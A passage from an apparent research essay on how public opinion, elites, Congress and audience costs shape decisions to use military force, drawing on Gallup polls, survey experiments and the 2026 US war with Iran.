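| Iraq, December 1998 | Obstruction of weapons inspectors | 74% | 13% |
| Libya, 1986 | Bombing of a Berlin nightclub used by U.S. soldiers | 71% | 21% |
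| Afghanistan and Sudan, 1998 | Embassy bombings | 66% | 19% |
| Iraq and Syria, 2014 | Conquests by ISIS and its killing of American hostages | 60% | 31% |
| Syria, 2017 | Chemical attack on Syrian civilians | 50% | 41% |
| Libya, 2011 | Government attacks on Libyan rebels and civilians | 47% | 37% |
| Iran, June 2026 | Nuclear program, missiles and support for armed groups | 34% | 63% |

Public support for force does not appear to require a prior attack on Americans. Approval averaged 72% for the four operations that followed such an attack and 78% for the three operations against Iraq over weapons or broken UN resolutions.

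In December 1998, American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days because it had refused to cooperate with weapons inspectors. Iraq had not recently attacked anyone, but 74% of Americans approved, more than had approved of the strikes after the embassy bombings four months earlier. Gallup told respondents that the chief UN inspector had found Iraq in breach of its agreement, which helped raise approval. It also interviewed only 543 people, all on the first evening. Even allowing for the poll's limits, a large majority supported bombing a country over its weapons.

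So a strike on a weapons program can be popular in the United States. However, all the examples in the table involve Iraq, and none is later than 2003. Iraq had recently lost a war to the United States and had accepted disarmament as a condition of the ceasefire. Another government with a secret program would lack most of that history. Only about half of Americans approved of the April 2018 strikes on three chemical weapons sites in Syria, although those strikes were brief and followed another suspected chemical attack.

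The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan went badly, and Roll Call's *Gallup* (2014) quotes Gallup's view that they had made Americans somewhat less supportive of military action. The partisan divide also grew, though not steadily. Republicans and Democrats were equally positive about fighting ISIS under President Obama in 2014, but 82% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats approved of Trump's strikes on Syria in 2017. By June 2026, the gap between the parties over Iran had widened to 71 points.

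Iran ranks last in the table partly because Gallup polled three months into the war, whereas most of the other figures are from the first few days, and approval usually falls over time. Hogenboom-Jones points out that a Quinnipiac poll found 40% approval among registered voters in early March. At 40%, Iran would still rank below every other action in the table, including Libya in 2011.

### Harm without bombs

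Cyberattacks fall between a weapons program, which hasn't hurt anyone, and an embassy bombing, which kills people in public. They can do damage without an explosion, and they have let researchers vary the kind of harm separately from its size.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider's *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) reports the best-known experiment, which tested whether Americans care more about the means of an attack or its effects. Each respondent read one of nine scenarios about an attack on an American power plant. The attacker used a cyberattack, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and the attack caused economic damage in some scenarios and deaths in others. Schneider's *Cross-Domain Deterrence and Cyberspace* (2018) outlines what appears to be the same design.

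Respondents judged an attack by its method as well as its effects. They were less willing to retaliate with force when a cyberattack wrecked a power plant than when another kind of attack did, even when they considered the damage comparable. Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, a gap that stops a conflict from spreading from one kind of weapon to another.

*What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) reports similar evidence from simulations and surveys. Players in an invented crisis could choose from many responses, and they often used cyber operations to avoid escalating. The study is about which weapons people choose rather than how they respond to provocations, but in both cases people treat cyber operations as something less than war.

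Ryan Shandler and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed more than 1,800 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel simulated television news reports of terrorist attacks. Cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliatory strikes only when they killed people. Anger, rather than fear, seemed to drive this support.

The two experiments are compatible because they make different comparisons. Kreps and Schneider show that a cyberattack provokes people less than a bomb that does equal damage, while Shandler and colleagues show that a cyberattack provokes people more when it kills than when it doesn't.

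People may be no less willing to bomb a program that has done no damage than to retaliate for a cyberattack. The cyber experiments tested support for punishing an attack that is over, while a preventive strike is meant to avert something much worse. About half of Americans supported airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in early 2026, because they could easily imagine what an Iranian bomb might do. But anger adds little support for a preventive strike, since there are no victims to be angry about. Support depends on fear of the future, and people have to believe their leader's account of it. Support would be harder to win for a strike on a computing facility than on a reactor, because fewer people have a clear picture of the danger.

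### Imminence, earlier attacks and deaths

The 2019 North Korea experiment gives the best estimate of how much an earlier attack by the target raises support for force. The share who preferred a conventional strike was roughly 11 points higher when the scenario included the attack on the Navy ship than in the no-attack version where that share was highest. With groups of around 500 people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 points. In the 2010 experiment, learning that the target wasn't a democracy raised support by about as much.

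An eleven-point increase in support would turn a divided public into a narrow majority. But that increase is much smaller than the gap in support between the August 1998 strikes and the war with Iran, so most of the gap must come from other factors, including the size of the operation and the president's standing with the other party.

Deaths may account for much of those 11 points. The attack on the ship killed Americans, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being attacked from the effect of losing people. The cyber experiments suggest that a bloodless attack would have added less. The victims' nationality seems to matter too. The gas attacks in Syria killed far more people than the nightclub bombing in Berlin, but Americans were much more supportive of bombing Libya in 1986 than Syria in 2013 or 2017.

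The evidence on imminence is the weakest of the three because none of these studies varied only how soon the danger would arrive. The closest comparison is from January 2003, when support was 30 points higher if Iraq already had banned weapons than if it only had the ability to make them. But a hidden arsenal would also have proved that Iraq was lying to the inspectors, and people may have wanted to punish Iraq for lying.

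Change Research's *Voters Question U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026) asked opponents of the Iran war what could change their minds. Many said nothing would. Among the rest, verifiable evidence of an imminent, direct threat to the United States and prior approval from Congress were among the most common answers. This fits the finding that most voters didn't think Iran had posed such a threat, but the Iraq polls showed that people don't always accurately predict what would persuade them.

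A leader can always claim that a program is about to produce a weapon, but can't make up an attack on an embassy. The Iraq War made warnings of an imminent weapon less convincing. One Republican told Change Research that he wanted "legitimate proof" that Iran was close to a bomb, after hearing for decades that it was only weeks away.

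## How elites differ from the public and how opinion reaches decisions

A president or prime minister orders airstrikes after hearing from advisers, generals and sometimes legislators. Public opinion can affect the decision only if these people share it or worry about it, and they can also try to sway the public. A president started the 2026 war with Iran without majority support, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters keep leaders from using force.

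### Do elites think differently about force?

Because decision-makers rarely answer surveys, researchers often experiment on ordinary citizens and hope that officials would react similarly. In 2022 Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, checked this by pooling experiments run on both elites and citizens and comparing the treatment effects. In an invented example, if learning that the target is a democracy lowered support for a strike by 11 points among citizens and by 8 among officials, the gap between the two effects would be 3 points. Kertzer had 162 such gaps, and only 19 of them (12%) were statistically significant after he corrected for the false positives that come from running many tests. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz 2022) reports that this result survived many of its checks.

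Elite samples are usually small, so a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. With 100 officials and 1,000 citizens, each group split evenly between two versions of a scenario, the margin of error on the gap is about 21 points, so one such experiment could easily miss a 10-point difference. Kertzer's result makes it unlikely that elites and citizens routinely reason in very different ways, but moderate differences are still possible.

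Elites and citizens can also respond alike to a detail but still differ widely in overall support. If half of citizens and a tenth of officials would use a nuclear weapon, a detail that adds 5 points in both groups leaves the 40-point gap unchanged. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, find substantial gaps of this kind. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that such gaps arise because most people know little about nuclear weapons and seldom think about them. Citizens who know or care more about the subject behave more like elites and are less likely to support nuclear use.

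Kertzer also found that elites and citizens hold similar foreign policy attitudes after he controlled for demographics. This helps explain why the two groups differ, but it is less useful for predicting a decision. If officials are more cautious than voters because they are older and better educated, a government threatened with a strike still faces those more cautious officials.

Elites are sometimes less cautious than the public. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, cites a study by the Eurasia Group Foundation in which 95% of foreign policy experts would use force if Russia invaded Estonia, compared with 54% of the public. In a 2017 Chicago Council survey, about two-thirds of party leaders called defending allies' security a very important goal, while fewer than four in ten ordinary Democrats and Republicans did.

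American experts seem more willing than the public to defend an ally and less willing to use a nuclear weapon. One explanation is that they take existing commitments and prohibitions more seriously. A conventional strike on an enrichment plant would neither keep a promise to an ally under attack nor break a taboo on a type of weapon, so I wouldn't guess from these results whether experts would be more or less hawkish than voters about bombing Iran.

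"Elites" is also a broad category. The Chicago Council's leader surveys include people from executive agencies, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media, interest groups and nonprofits. Most of them will never take part in a president's decision about whether to strike. Their views matter mainly because officials come from this group and because its members argue about the decision in public.

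### How Israeli legislators reacted to public opinion

The best direct evidence that public opinion affects individual decision-makers is an experiment on Israeli legislators by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo. The supplementary information for *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* gives the full scenario, in which ten armed terrorists come out of a tunnel near the Lebanese border, planning to take civilians hostage. Israeli soldiers catch some of them, but several soldiers are wounded and the other terrorists escape back into Lebanon. The government is considering sending special forces and planes to attack the terrorists' bases.

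One group of legislators read that more than 75% of voters wanted the attack and that citizens were demonstrating for it, while the other group read that more than 75% opposed it and that citizens were demonstrating against it. That difference alone made the first group more willing to use force.

The researchers found contact details for 288 current and former members of parliament, and 87 of them answered. The sample was unusually senior, since 43% had been ministers or deputy ministers and four had been prime minister or vice prime minister. But it was small, with about 43 people in each group. Chance could produce a gap of 20 points between groups of that size, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Three-quarters of the respondents had left parliament and no longer had seats to lose. Left-wing parties were overrepresented and religious parties underrepresented.

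The scenario gave public opinion more influence than it might have over a preventive strike. The terrorists had already attacked, and the public was overwhelmingly on one side. The legislators also read that the security establishment was divided, so they couldn't simply defer to it. American opinion on striking Iran in February 2026 was far less clear. Support depended heavily on how pollsters asked the question, so a legislator could have cited a poll for either position.

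The political damage that legislators expected from defying the public could push a government toward war or away from it. The survey covered both a government that went to war against the public's wishes and one that refused to fight a war the public wanted, with the same list of possible penalties for each, including lost seats and the fall of the government. If the legislators are right about those penalties, strong public support for a strike could make it hard for a government to hold back.

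Other groups of elites also respond to public opinion, according to two experiments summarized in *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin 2026). Chu and Recchia (2022) found that showing British legislators data on public opinion changed their views on international issues. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance makes military officers wary of recommending force. The second finding may matter more for a strike, because officers draw up the president's options. If they play down an option because they expect voters to dislike it, public opinion has affected the decision even if the president never looks at a poll.

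*Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees in policy roles. The experiment varied how much of the public supported a nuclear strike. High support made participants notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It made less difference when an enemy had already used a nuclear weapon. A preventive strike resembles first use in that nobody has attacked yet, so public opinion may count for more in preventive strikes than in retaliation. However, that is an inference from nuclear strikes to conventional ones, and officials may worry less about public opinion in a conventional strike.

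### What leaders think the public wants

In all these experiments, the researchers told participants what the public thought, but real officials have to judge public opinion for themselves, and they often get it wrong. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. On average, the elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

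Kertzer and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how one person guesses another group's opinion:

estimate = *D* × own view + (1 − *D*) × stereotype

*D* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the person feels to the group. In an invented example, an official rates a proposed mission at 80 out of 100, feels little similarity to ordinary voters (*D* = 0.2) and assumes that voters would rate it at 30. The official's estimate of public opinion is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40. If voters would actually rate the mission at 60, the estimate is 20 points too low. In domestic politics, American politicians tend to make the opposite mistake and exaggerate how much voters agree with them.

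In an accompanying experiment, elites also underestimated how much an endorsement from an international organization raises public support. In the seven-country experiment on striking a nuclear program, people in every country preferred an international mission to an attack by their own country alone. A leader who doesn't realize this may not seek a mandate for a preventive strike.

An official who overestimates how isolationist the public is should tend to be too cautious about using force, at least if votes are the main concern. But presidents have gone ahead with military action they believed voters didn't want. Obama intervened in Libya even though his chief of staff opposed it and pointed out that voters hadn't punished the party for doing too little in the Middle East. Kertzer and colleagues cite this account from Obama's memoir. They also cite John Bolton, a former national security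 adviser, who says Trump often brought up his supporters' dislike of foreign interventions in his first term, though Trump has since attacked Iran twice.

### Voters choosing between hawks and doves

Public opinion can also influence policy before a crisis begins, if voters elect leaders who share their views on force. Political scientists call this "selection," and it could work even if leaders never looked at polls. They use "responsiveness" to mean a sitting leader's reaction to public opinion.

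*Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* tested selection by asking respondents to choose between hypothetical parties or candidates in four pairs. The options varied at random in their positions on security, the economy and religion, and in traits such as the leader's gender and experience. The table shows how many percentage points support fell among voters with the strongest views when a party or candidate moved from the voter's own end of the scale to the opposite end. I calculated these figures from the regression results in the supplement.

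| Voter's own position | Israel, 2016 | United States, April 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely dovish | 37 | 32 |
| Definitely hawkish | 42 | 18 |
| Definitely socialist | 28 | 22 |
| Definitely capitalist | 10 | 34 |
| Religion should have no role | 37 | 36 |
| Religion should have the largest role | 35 | 32 |

Committed doves in the United States punished hawkish candidates more than committed hawks punished dovish ones. Only 9% of the American sample were committed hawks, so the estimate for them is rough. By comparison, an Israeli party gained less than 3 points if its leader had been a senior officer rather than only a conscript.

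Moderate voters also cared about security policy, and there were many more of them. If we weight all the results by the number of hawks and doves in each sample, a definitely hawkish candidate would do about 10 points worse than a definitely dovish one in the United States, while a definitely hawkish party would do about 12 points better in Israel. This fits the evidence that Israelis are much more willing than Americans to bomb a nuclear program. A government threatened by Israel should therefore expect Israeli elections to produce leaders willing to carry out the threat.

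The experiments probably exaggerate how much security policy matters in a real election. Respondents had to confirm which policies differed within each pair before choosing, and the main analysis left out everyone who failed the attention checks, nearly a third of the American sample. The candidates in the April 2017 American experiment also had no party labels. Most voters in a real election start with the label and may never learn a candidate's views on Iran.

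Selection also requires candidates to do what voters expect. The experiment describes candidates as "definitely hawkish" or "definitely dovish", with no chance that the description is wrong. In his victory speech in November 2024, Trump said that he was going to stop wars rather than start them. Some Americans voted for him because they wanted fewer wars, but he then ordered two bombing campaigns against Iran.

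### When voters follow politicians

Elite cue theory holds that influence runs from leaders to the public. Most people have little time to study uranium enrichment, so they adopt the position of a politician or party they trust. If the theory is right, a leader doesn't have to wait for public support before announcing a strike, because the announcement will increase support.

The political scientist John Zaller gave the most influential account of how leaders shape public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argues that people have to hear a message before it can change their minds, and that they tend to reject messages that conflict with their existing loyalties. If so, the people who follow politics most closely should support a war the most when leaders of both parties support it, and should be the most divided by party when the leaders disagree. The shift among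 Republicans in June 2025 fits this account, since those who had heard the most about the raid on Iran approved of it the most.

Field experiments provide stronger evidence that politicians can change minds. For *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) worked with legislators who wrote to their own constituents. Voters moved toward the positions their legislators announced, even when the legislators gave little argument for them. Voters also didn't judge legislators more harshly for taking positions they had disagreed with. But changing voters' minds about an ordinary policy question is much easier than changing their minds about a war, which they see on television and which may raise gas prices.

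Generals and intelligence chiefs can also give cues. In 2011, Meir Dagan, who had just retired as head of Israel's Mossad intelligence agency, publicly ridiculed the idea of bombing Iran. His criticism may have contributed to Israelis' reluctance in 2012 to attack without American help, although they had plenty of other reasons to worry about fighting Iran alone. In the United States, such cues could be powerful because people tend to trust the military more than politicians. Maxey (2025) finds in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq widened that gap.

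The public often disagrees with a united elite, so it doesn't simply repeat what elites say. The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* describes an argument by Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff that people may lack information about foreign policy but still have principles. Someone who thinks it is wrong to attack first, for example, can oppose a preventive strike without a senator's advice. People also listen to friends and neighbors, not only to politicians.

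#### Opposition without much leadership

The 2026 war was a good test of whether Democratic voters needed their leaders' guidance to form an opinion. According to Ramsay and Gallagher, Democratic politicians mostly called for Congress to vote on the war and avoided saying how they would deal with Iran. In an April Navigator poll, 80% of Democrats still called the war the wrong decision, but only 65% trusted their own party to handle the conflict. At least 15% of Democrats therefore opposed the war without trusting their party to handle it.

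Cues may still have played a part. Adam Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009) argues that voters can take a cue from a politician they dislike by adopting the opposite view. A Democrat who knew only that Trump had started the war might have opposed it for that reason. This would explain why Democrats needed so little guidance, but it works less well for independents, about three in five of whom also did not support the war. Many independents lean toward one party, but as a group they have no leader to follow or reject.

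Trump's supporters didn't accept everything either. When he threatened in a social media post that "a whole civilization will die tonight", 75% of Americans reacted negatively and 20% positively. Ramsay and Gallagher conclude that the remark was a problem for almost half of his supporters. In late March, most Republicans still supported the war, but 40% of Republicans wanted to end American involvement quickly even if the United States didn't achieve all its goals.

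Republicans supported Trump's decision to go to war more readily than they accepted everything that came with it. For a threat against a weapons program, that initial support matters most. A president can probably count on enough partisan support to begin a strike, but may lose it if the strike turns into a long war.

### Going to war without a majority

Israeli legislators became more cautious when they read that the public opposed an attack. Trump attacked Iran in February 2026 even though nearly every poll showed less than majority support, but he had several reasons to worry less about public opinion than the legislators did.

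President Trump was in his second term, and the Constitution bars a third. Most Republicans were on his side before the war began. A president who expects supporters to come around after the first strike, as they had in June 2025, will see that as enough support to start with. The legislators in the experiment read about demonstrations and letters from citizens, but this attack was a surprise, so opponents had no particular date or plan to organize against.

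Earlier wars may also have made it easier for presidents to use force without public support. Maxey argues that the public's deference to the president at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq allowed institutional changes that are hard to reverse. Presidents still have the powers they gained then, even though the public is now less deferential.

Public opinion may have affected what kind of war Trump chose. In March 2026 polls, between 60% and 78% of Americans opposed sending ground troops, much stronger opposition than airstrikes faced. The United States began with an air campaign. But Iran is mountainous and has about 90 million people, so a president might have avoided an invasion even if voters had wanted one.

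Political scientists have also argued that the people around a leader constrain the use of force more than the public does. Elizabeth Saunders, whose work Kertzer and colleagues cite, points out that leaders can keep foreign policy out of public view by winning over the prominent people whose objections voters would notice. For Trump, those people included Republican leaders in Congress. As long as they stayed loyal, most criticism came from Democrats, whom Republican voters were unlikely to believe.

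### Why Congress did not stop the war

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. Presidents have avoided the deadline, as in 2011, when the Obama administration argued that the air campaign in Libya didn't count as "hostilities".

A few days after the June 2025 raid, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution that would have required congressional approval for further force against Iran. Only one senator from each party voted against their party. When the larger war began in 2026, Trump again acted without authorization, and members of Congress introduced another war-powers resolution. By early December, no such measure had ended the war, although most Americans wanted Congress to end it.

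Congress can fail to follow the majority even when its members pay close attention to voters, because each member answers to different voters. A Republican senator has to win a Republican primary, and most Republicans approved of the war, so supporting it was responsive to those voters. In the Israeli experiment, by contrast, legislators received information about the country's voters as a whole.

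Opponents of a war need two-thirds of both chambers to override a presidential veto, so 34 senators are enough to sustain it. A war can therefore continue against the wishes of most Americans as long as the president's party stays united. A foreign government judging whether a president could carry out an unpopular threat should look at polls of the president's party as well as national ones.

Voters may also hesitate to stop a war that has already begun. At the start of the war, 62% told CNN that Trump should need approval for further military action, and 23% disagreed. A week later, a poll for the Institute for Middle East Understanding described a resolution that would also remove troops deployed for the war, and only 51% supported it, while 44% opposed it. Ramsay and Gallagher suggest that mentioning the practical difficulty of stopping a major war may have reduced support. But the gap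 between support and opposition narrowed partly because fewer people were undecided in the second poll.

### Electoral effects and the November midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, about eight months after the war began. The result is consistent with voters punishing Trump's party for an unpopular war, but the president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except those of 1998 and 2002. To measure the war's effect, we would need to know how many seats Republicans would have lost without it.

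In August, Ramsay and Gallagher thought hostility to the war was helping Democratic candidates beyond the usual midterm swing, but they said the size of the effect wasn't yet clear. Trump's approval rating was then five points lower than before the war. Other issues probably contributed to that drop, and higher gas prices could have lost Republicans votes even among people with no firm opinion on bombing Iran.

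In a late April ABC/Washington Post poll, 34% of respondents trusted the Democrats more to handle the situation with Iran, 32% trusted the Republicans more, and 29% trusted neither. Public preference for the Democrats' Iran plan therefore doesn't explain their win. The war may still have helped them, since voters can punish one party without having much faith in the other.

The June 2025 raid seems to have done Trump little political harm. It was no more popular at first than the 2026 war, but it was over within days and oil kept flowing through the Strait of Hormuz. Politicians who expect voters to punish an unpopular strike may be thinking of a long war. A leader who expects the next raid to be short too has less reason to fear the voters, though Trump may also have expected a short campaign in February 2026.

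A midterm defeat doesn't force a president to end a war. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November 2006, when the Iraq war was deeply unpopular. Two months later, George W. Bush announced that he was sending more than 20,000 additional troops. The new Democratic majority passed a spending bill with a timetable for withdrawal, Bush vetoed it, and Congress then funded the war without one. The Democrats who take over in January 2027 will have the same options. They can pass a bill to end the Iran war, which Trump can veto, or they can refuse to fund it and risk being accused of abandoning American forces during a war.

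## What leaders lose by threatening and backing down

If voters punish leaders for empty threats, a penalty known as an audience cost, a leader who publicly threatens to bomb a nuclear program will find it harder to back down. How much harder depends on why voters object. People who never wanted the strike may dislike that the leader threatened it but still approve of the decision to back down.

### Fearon's argument

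The economist Thomas Schelling compared international crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that leaders can commit themselves in a similar way by making threats in front of their own voters. In his model, two leaders face off in public, and at any point either of them can attack, give way or raise the stakes further. Giving way costs a leader support at home, and the loss grows the longer the confrontation has lasted.

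A threat then conveys information in four steps:

1. The leader threatens force in public, which raises the price of a later retreat.
2. Leaders who don't intend to fight expect to end up paying that price, so they have a reason not to make the threat.
3. The leaders who make it anyway are therefore more likely than others to mean it.
4. The target understands this and takes the threat more seriously.

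A threat can also change what the leader wants to do. A president who would have let the matter drop may, after making a threat, find war less damaging than retreat. Once one leader is committed to fighting rather than retreating, the other does best to give in. But both may commit themselves before either learns how determined the other is, and then they fight over something that neither thought worth a war at the start. Fearon expected democracies to do well in such contests because their leaders answer to voters.

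Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, identify four assumptions behind the argument and doubt all of them:

- Leaders are willing to give up flexibility by making clear threats.
- Voters care whether a leader's actions match the threat, apart from whether they like the policy.
- Breaking a threat costs more than ignoring the same challenge without having threatened anything.
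- The target knows how all this works and expects it to matter.

A threat is fully binding only if the penalty for backing down is also larger than the political cost of fighting. That is plausible when the war would be popular, but much less certain for a preventive strike that half the public opposes.

### Approval after an empty threat

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments because it is rarely possible to tell from history how voters would have judged a leader who had made no threat. Respondents read about a country that invades its neighbor. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In the other, the president threatens to use the military against the invader but never sends troops. The invader wins in both versions, so any difference in approval comes from the threat and the failure to carry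 it out.

The president who had made the empty threat was less popular under a wide range of conditions. Retreating after American forces had begun fighting hurt the president's popularity more than retreating from a verbal threat, but adding a show of force to the threat made no detectable difference. Respondents who disapproved often said that the president had been inconsistent or incompetent, or had damaged the country's credibility.

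The show-of-force result was a problem for Fearon's model, in which leaders gradually make it harder for themselves to back down before any fighting starts. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that presidents can do this by making their threats more specific. In their first experiment, conducted in 2006 with 10,400 American respondents, 40% approved when the president said the country would stay out of a conflict. Approval was 25% when the president said the United States would "not tolerate" an invasion and then did nothing, and 16% when the president promised that the military would protect the smaller country and then did nothing. The vague threat therefore had an audience cost of 15 percentage points, and the specific one 24.

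A second experiment, with 2,500 people in October 2008, compared backing down with going to war. More than 4,000 American troops died in both of the imagined wars.

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Said the country would stay out, and stayed out | 35% |
| Made a specific threat, then backed down | 24% |
| Made the threat, fought for a year and failed | 40% |
| Made the threat, fought for a year and won | 55% |

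Approval of a president who had made the threat was 16 points higher if he then lost a war than if he backed down. Approval was highest when the foreign government gave in to the threat, though the difference between that and winning a war could be due to chance.

These figures measure how people judge a leader who backs down, which ordinary polls miss. Trager and Vavreck point out that even if most people say on the eve of a war that they would prefer peace, they may still think less of a president who gets it by backing down. So a poll in which 45% oppose bombing an enrichment plant doesn't show how those people would judge a president who had promised to bomb it and didn't.

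However, the president in these experiments is defending a small country against an invader, the kind of war Americans have usually found easiest to support. A preventive strike doesn't defend a country from invasion, so approval of the war would probably be lower. The penalty for backing down might also be lower, because the president would be leaving a program running rather than letting a country fall. Gallup's June 2026 approval figure for the war with Iran was only 6 points below the figure for the lost war in the experiment. But Gallup asked about the military action itself, and it is unknown how the public would have judged Trump if he had threatened Iran and then backed down.

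#### The president's party

Presidents of both parties lost about the same amount of approval when they made a threat and backed down, but after losing a war, a Democrat had 47% approval and a Republican had 34%. Trager and Vavreck think voters see Democrats as reluctant to fight, so a Democrat who goes to war seems more likely to have had no choice. If backing down leaves either president at 24%, a Democrat's approval would be 23 points higher after fighting and losing, and a Republican's only 10 points higher.

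On those numbers, a Republican has less reason than a Democrat to carry out a threat that could go badly. But the groups were small, with fewer than 180 people reading about a lost war under presidents of either party. The survey also took place when George W. Bush was very unpopular and fighting two wars. A later test on 664 students tried to remove Bush's influence by describing a Democratic president as either hawkish or dovish, and the results were similar.

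#### Do voters care about the country's reputation?

Respondents may dislike empty threats simply because they dislike politicians who say one thing and do another. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that the standard experiment measures this aversion, which would lower approval in any area of policy. If so, the experiments don't show that voters worry about their country's reputation abroad.

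A president seeking re-election has no reason to care which of these motives loses votes. The objection matters more for how well the results apply to a real crisis. In the vignette, the president breaks the promise a few lines after making it, but in real life weeks may pass, and voters may never see the two statements side by side unless an opponent or a journalist reminds them.

### Punishing the threat itself

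Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that voters can punish a president who threatens force and backs down both for making the threat and for not carrying it out. The approval lost by making the threat is the belligerence cost, and the approval lost by backing down is the inconsistency cost. Comparing approval of this president with approval of one who stays silent gives only the total. To separate the two costs, a researcher also needs to know how people judge a president who makes the threat and carries it out, because that president has been belligerent but not inconsistent.

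Their experiment suggested that earlier studies had overstated how much people care about inconsistency. This matters because only the inconsistency cost gives a leader a reason to follow through on a threat. A president who has to choose between striking and retreating has already incurred the belligerence cost, and neither choice will undo it.

Suppose that 45% of voters would approve of a president who left a nuclear program alone, and that bombing it would cost 10 points in its own right. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) In both rows below, the audience cost is 16 points, but it divides differently:

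| Belligerence cost | Inconsistency cost | Approval after backing down | Approval after bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 29% | 31% |
| 12 | 4 | 29% | 23% |

The president does slightly better by bombing in the top row but better by backing down in the bottom row, even though an experiment like Tomz's would find the same audience cost in both. In general, a vote-seeking leader who has made a threat has reason to carry it out only if the inconsistency cost is greater than the approval the strike itself would lose.

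Unpopular strikes probably look more like the bottom row. People who think it is wrong or reckless to bomb a country that has attacked no one would object to the bombing, and are likely to object to the threat too. So the belligerence cost should be largest where following through would also lose the leader the most support. The invasion experiments may not have detected this. Presidents who threatened an invader and got their way were the most popular, so the threat itself can't have bothered many people. A threat to bomb a laboratory would presumably bother more of them.

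In later research on how the public thinks about reputation, Kertzer and Brutger found that hawks worried about their country looking inconsistent, while doves were just as worried about it looking belligerent. A leader whose supporters are mostly hawks therefore has more to lose by backing down. Just before the 2026 war, for example, most Republicans supported attacking Iran, though only about a quarter of Americans overall did. A president who worries mainly about the party's own voters can find it hard to back down even from a threat that is unpopular in the country as a whole.

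The belligerence cost could make a threat more believable in another way. A president who knowingly gives up approval to make a threat must care about the issue, just as a government that mobilizes its army at great expense shows that it is serious. But targets may not reason this way. Experiments by Kai Quek, which Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) cite in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, found that more determined players were more willing to pay such up-front costs, but that their opponents didn't find their threats any more credible.

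### Excuses for backing down

Leaders can often reduce the penalty for backing down by explaining why they did it. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz ran an experiment like Tomz's in which the president could point to new information that made backing down sensible. Audience costs then "shrink dramatically", they write, as quoted by Snyder and Borghard. The explanation apparently has to include new information, because the penalty was no smaller when Trager and Vavreck had the president say only that using force was not in American interests at the time and that diplomacy would continue.

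A leader who has threatened a weapons program should find it unusually easy to justify backing down with new information, because intelligence about such programs changes constantly and the public can't check it. In 1984 the Reagan administration warned that it would not accept Soviet MiG fighter aircraft in Nicaragua, then dropped the threat after learning that the Soviets weren't sending any. In December 2007, American intelligence agencies announced that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear weapon four years earlier, which would have given President Bush a respectable reason to stop talking about force.

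The target can also give the leader an excuse to back down by letting inspectors in, pausing enrichment for a few months, or releasing a prisoner, any of which the leader can call a success. Snyder and Borghard list other ways governments have saved face, such as claiming that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a boycott or a larger defense budget counted as carrying out the threat.

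Leaders can also limit the damage by doing something less drastic than they threatened. Erik Lin-Greenberg found that presidents who had promised an invasion lost less approval if they substituted airstrikes or sanctions than if they did nothing. For a leader who has threatened airstrikes, the substitute might be a cyberattack or sabotage. The threat then still pressures the leader to act, but the target can't infer from it that airstrikes will follow.

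Voters also punish leaders who go to war after promising not to. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015) compares presidents who back out of a conflict after promising to fight with presidents who go in after promising to stay out. Both lost support, but those who backed out lost more, partly because people respond differently to new information in the two cases. A president who promised voters fewer wars, as Trump did in 2024, and then threatens to bomb a nuclear program will have broken his word however the crisis ends, but he should lose more support by backing down than by striking.

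### Vague threats

The simplest way to avoid a penalty is never to promise anything specific. American presidents have often said of Iran that "all options are on the table", which implies that bombing is possible without committing anyone to it. A study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which Snyder and Borghard rely on, found that governments usually left open when and how they would respond and what would provoke them. Governments that did issue a clear ultimatum had almost always decided to fight already, and some were looking for a pretext to attack.

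For years the United States hinted that it might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. In 2000 the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that even these vague threats could bind a president, a problem he called the commitment trap. If the hints failed to prevent such an attack, the president would feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to keep a reputation for honoring commitments.

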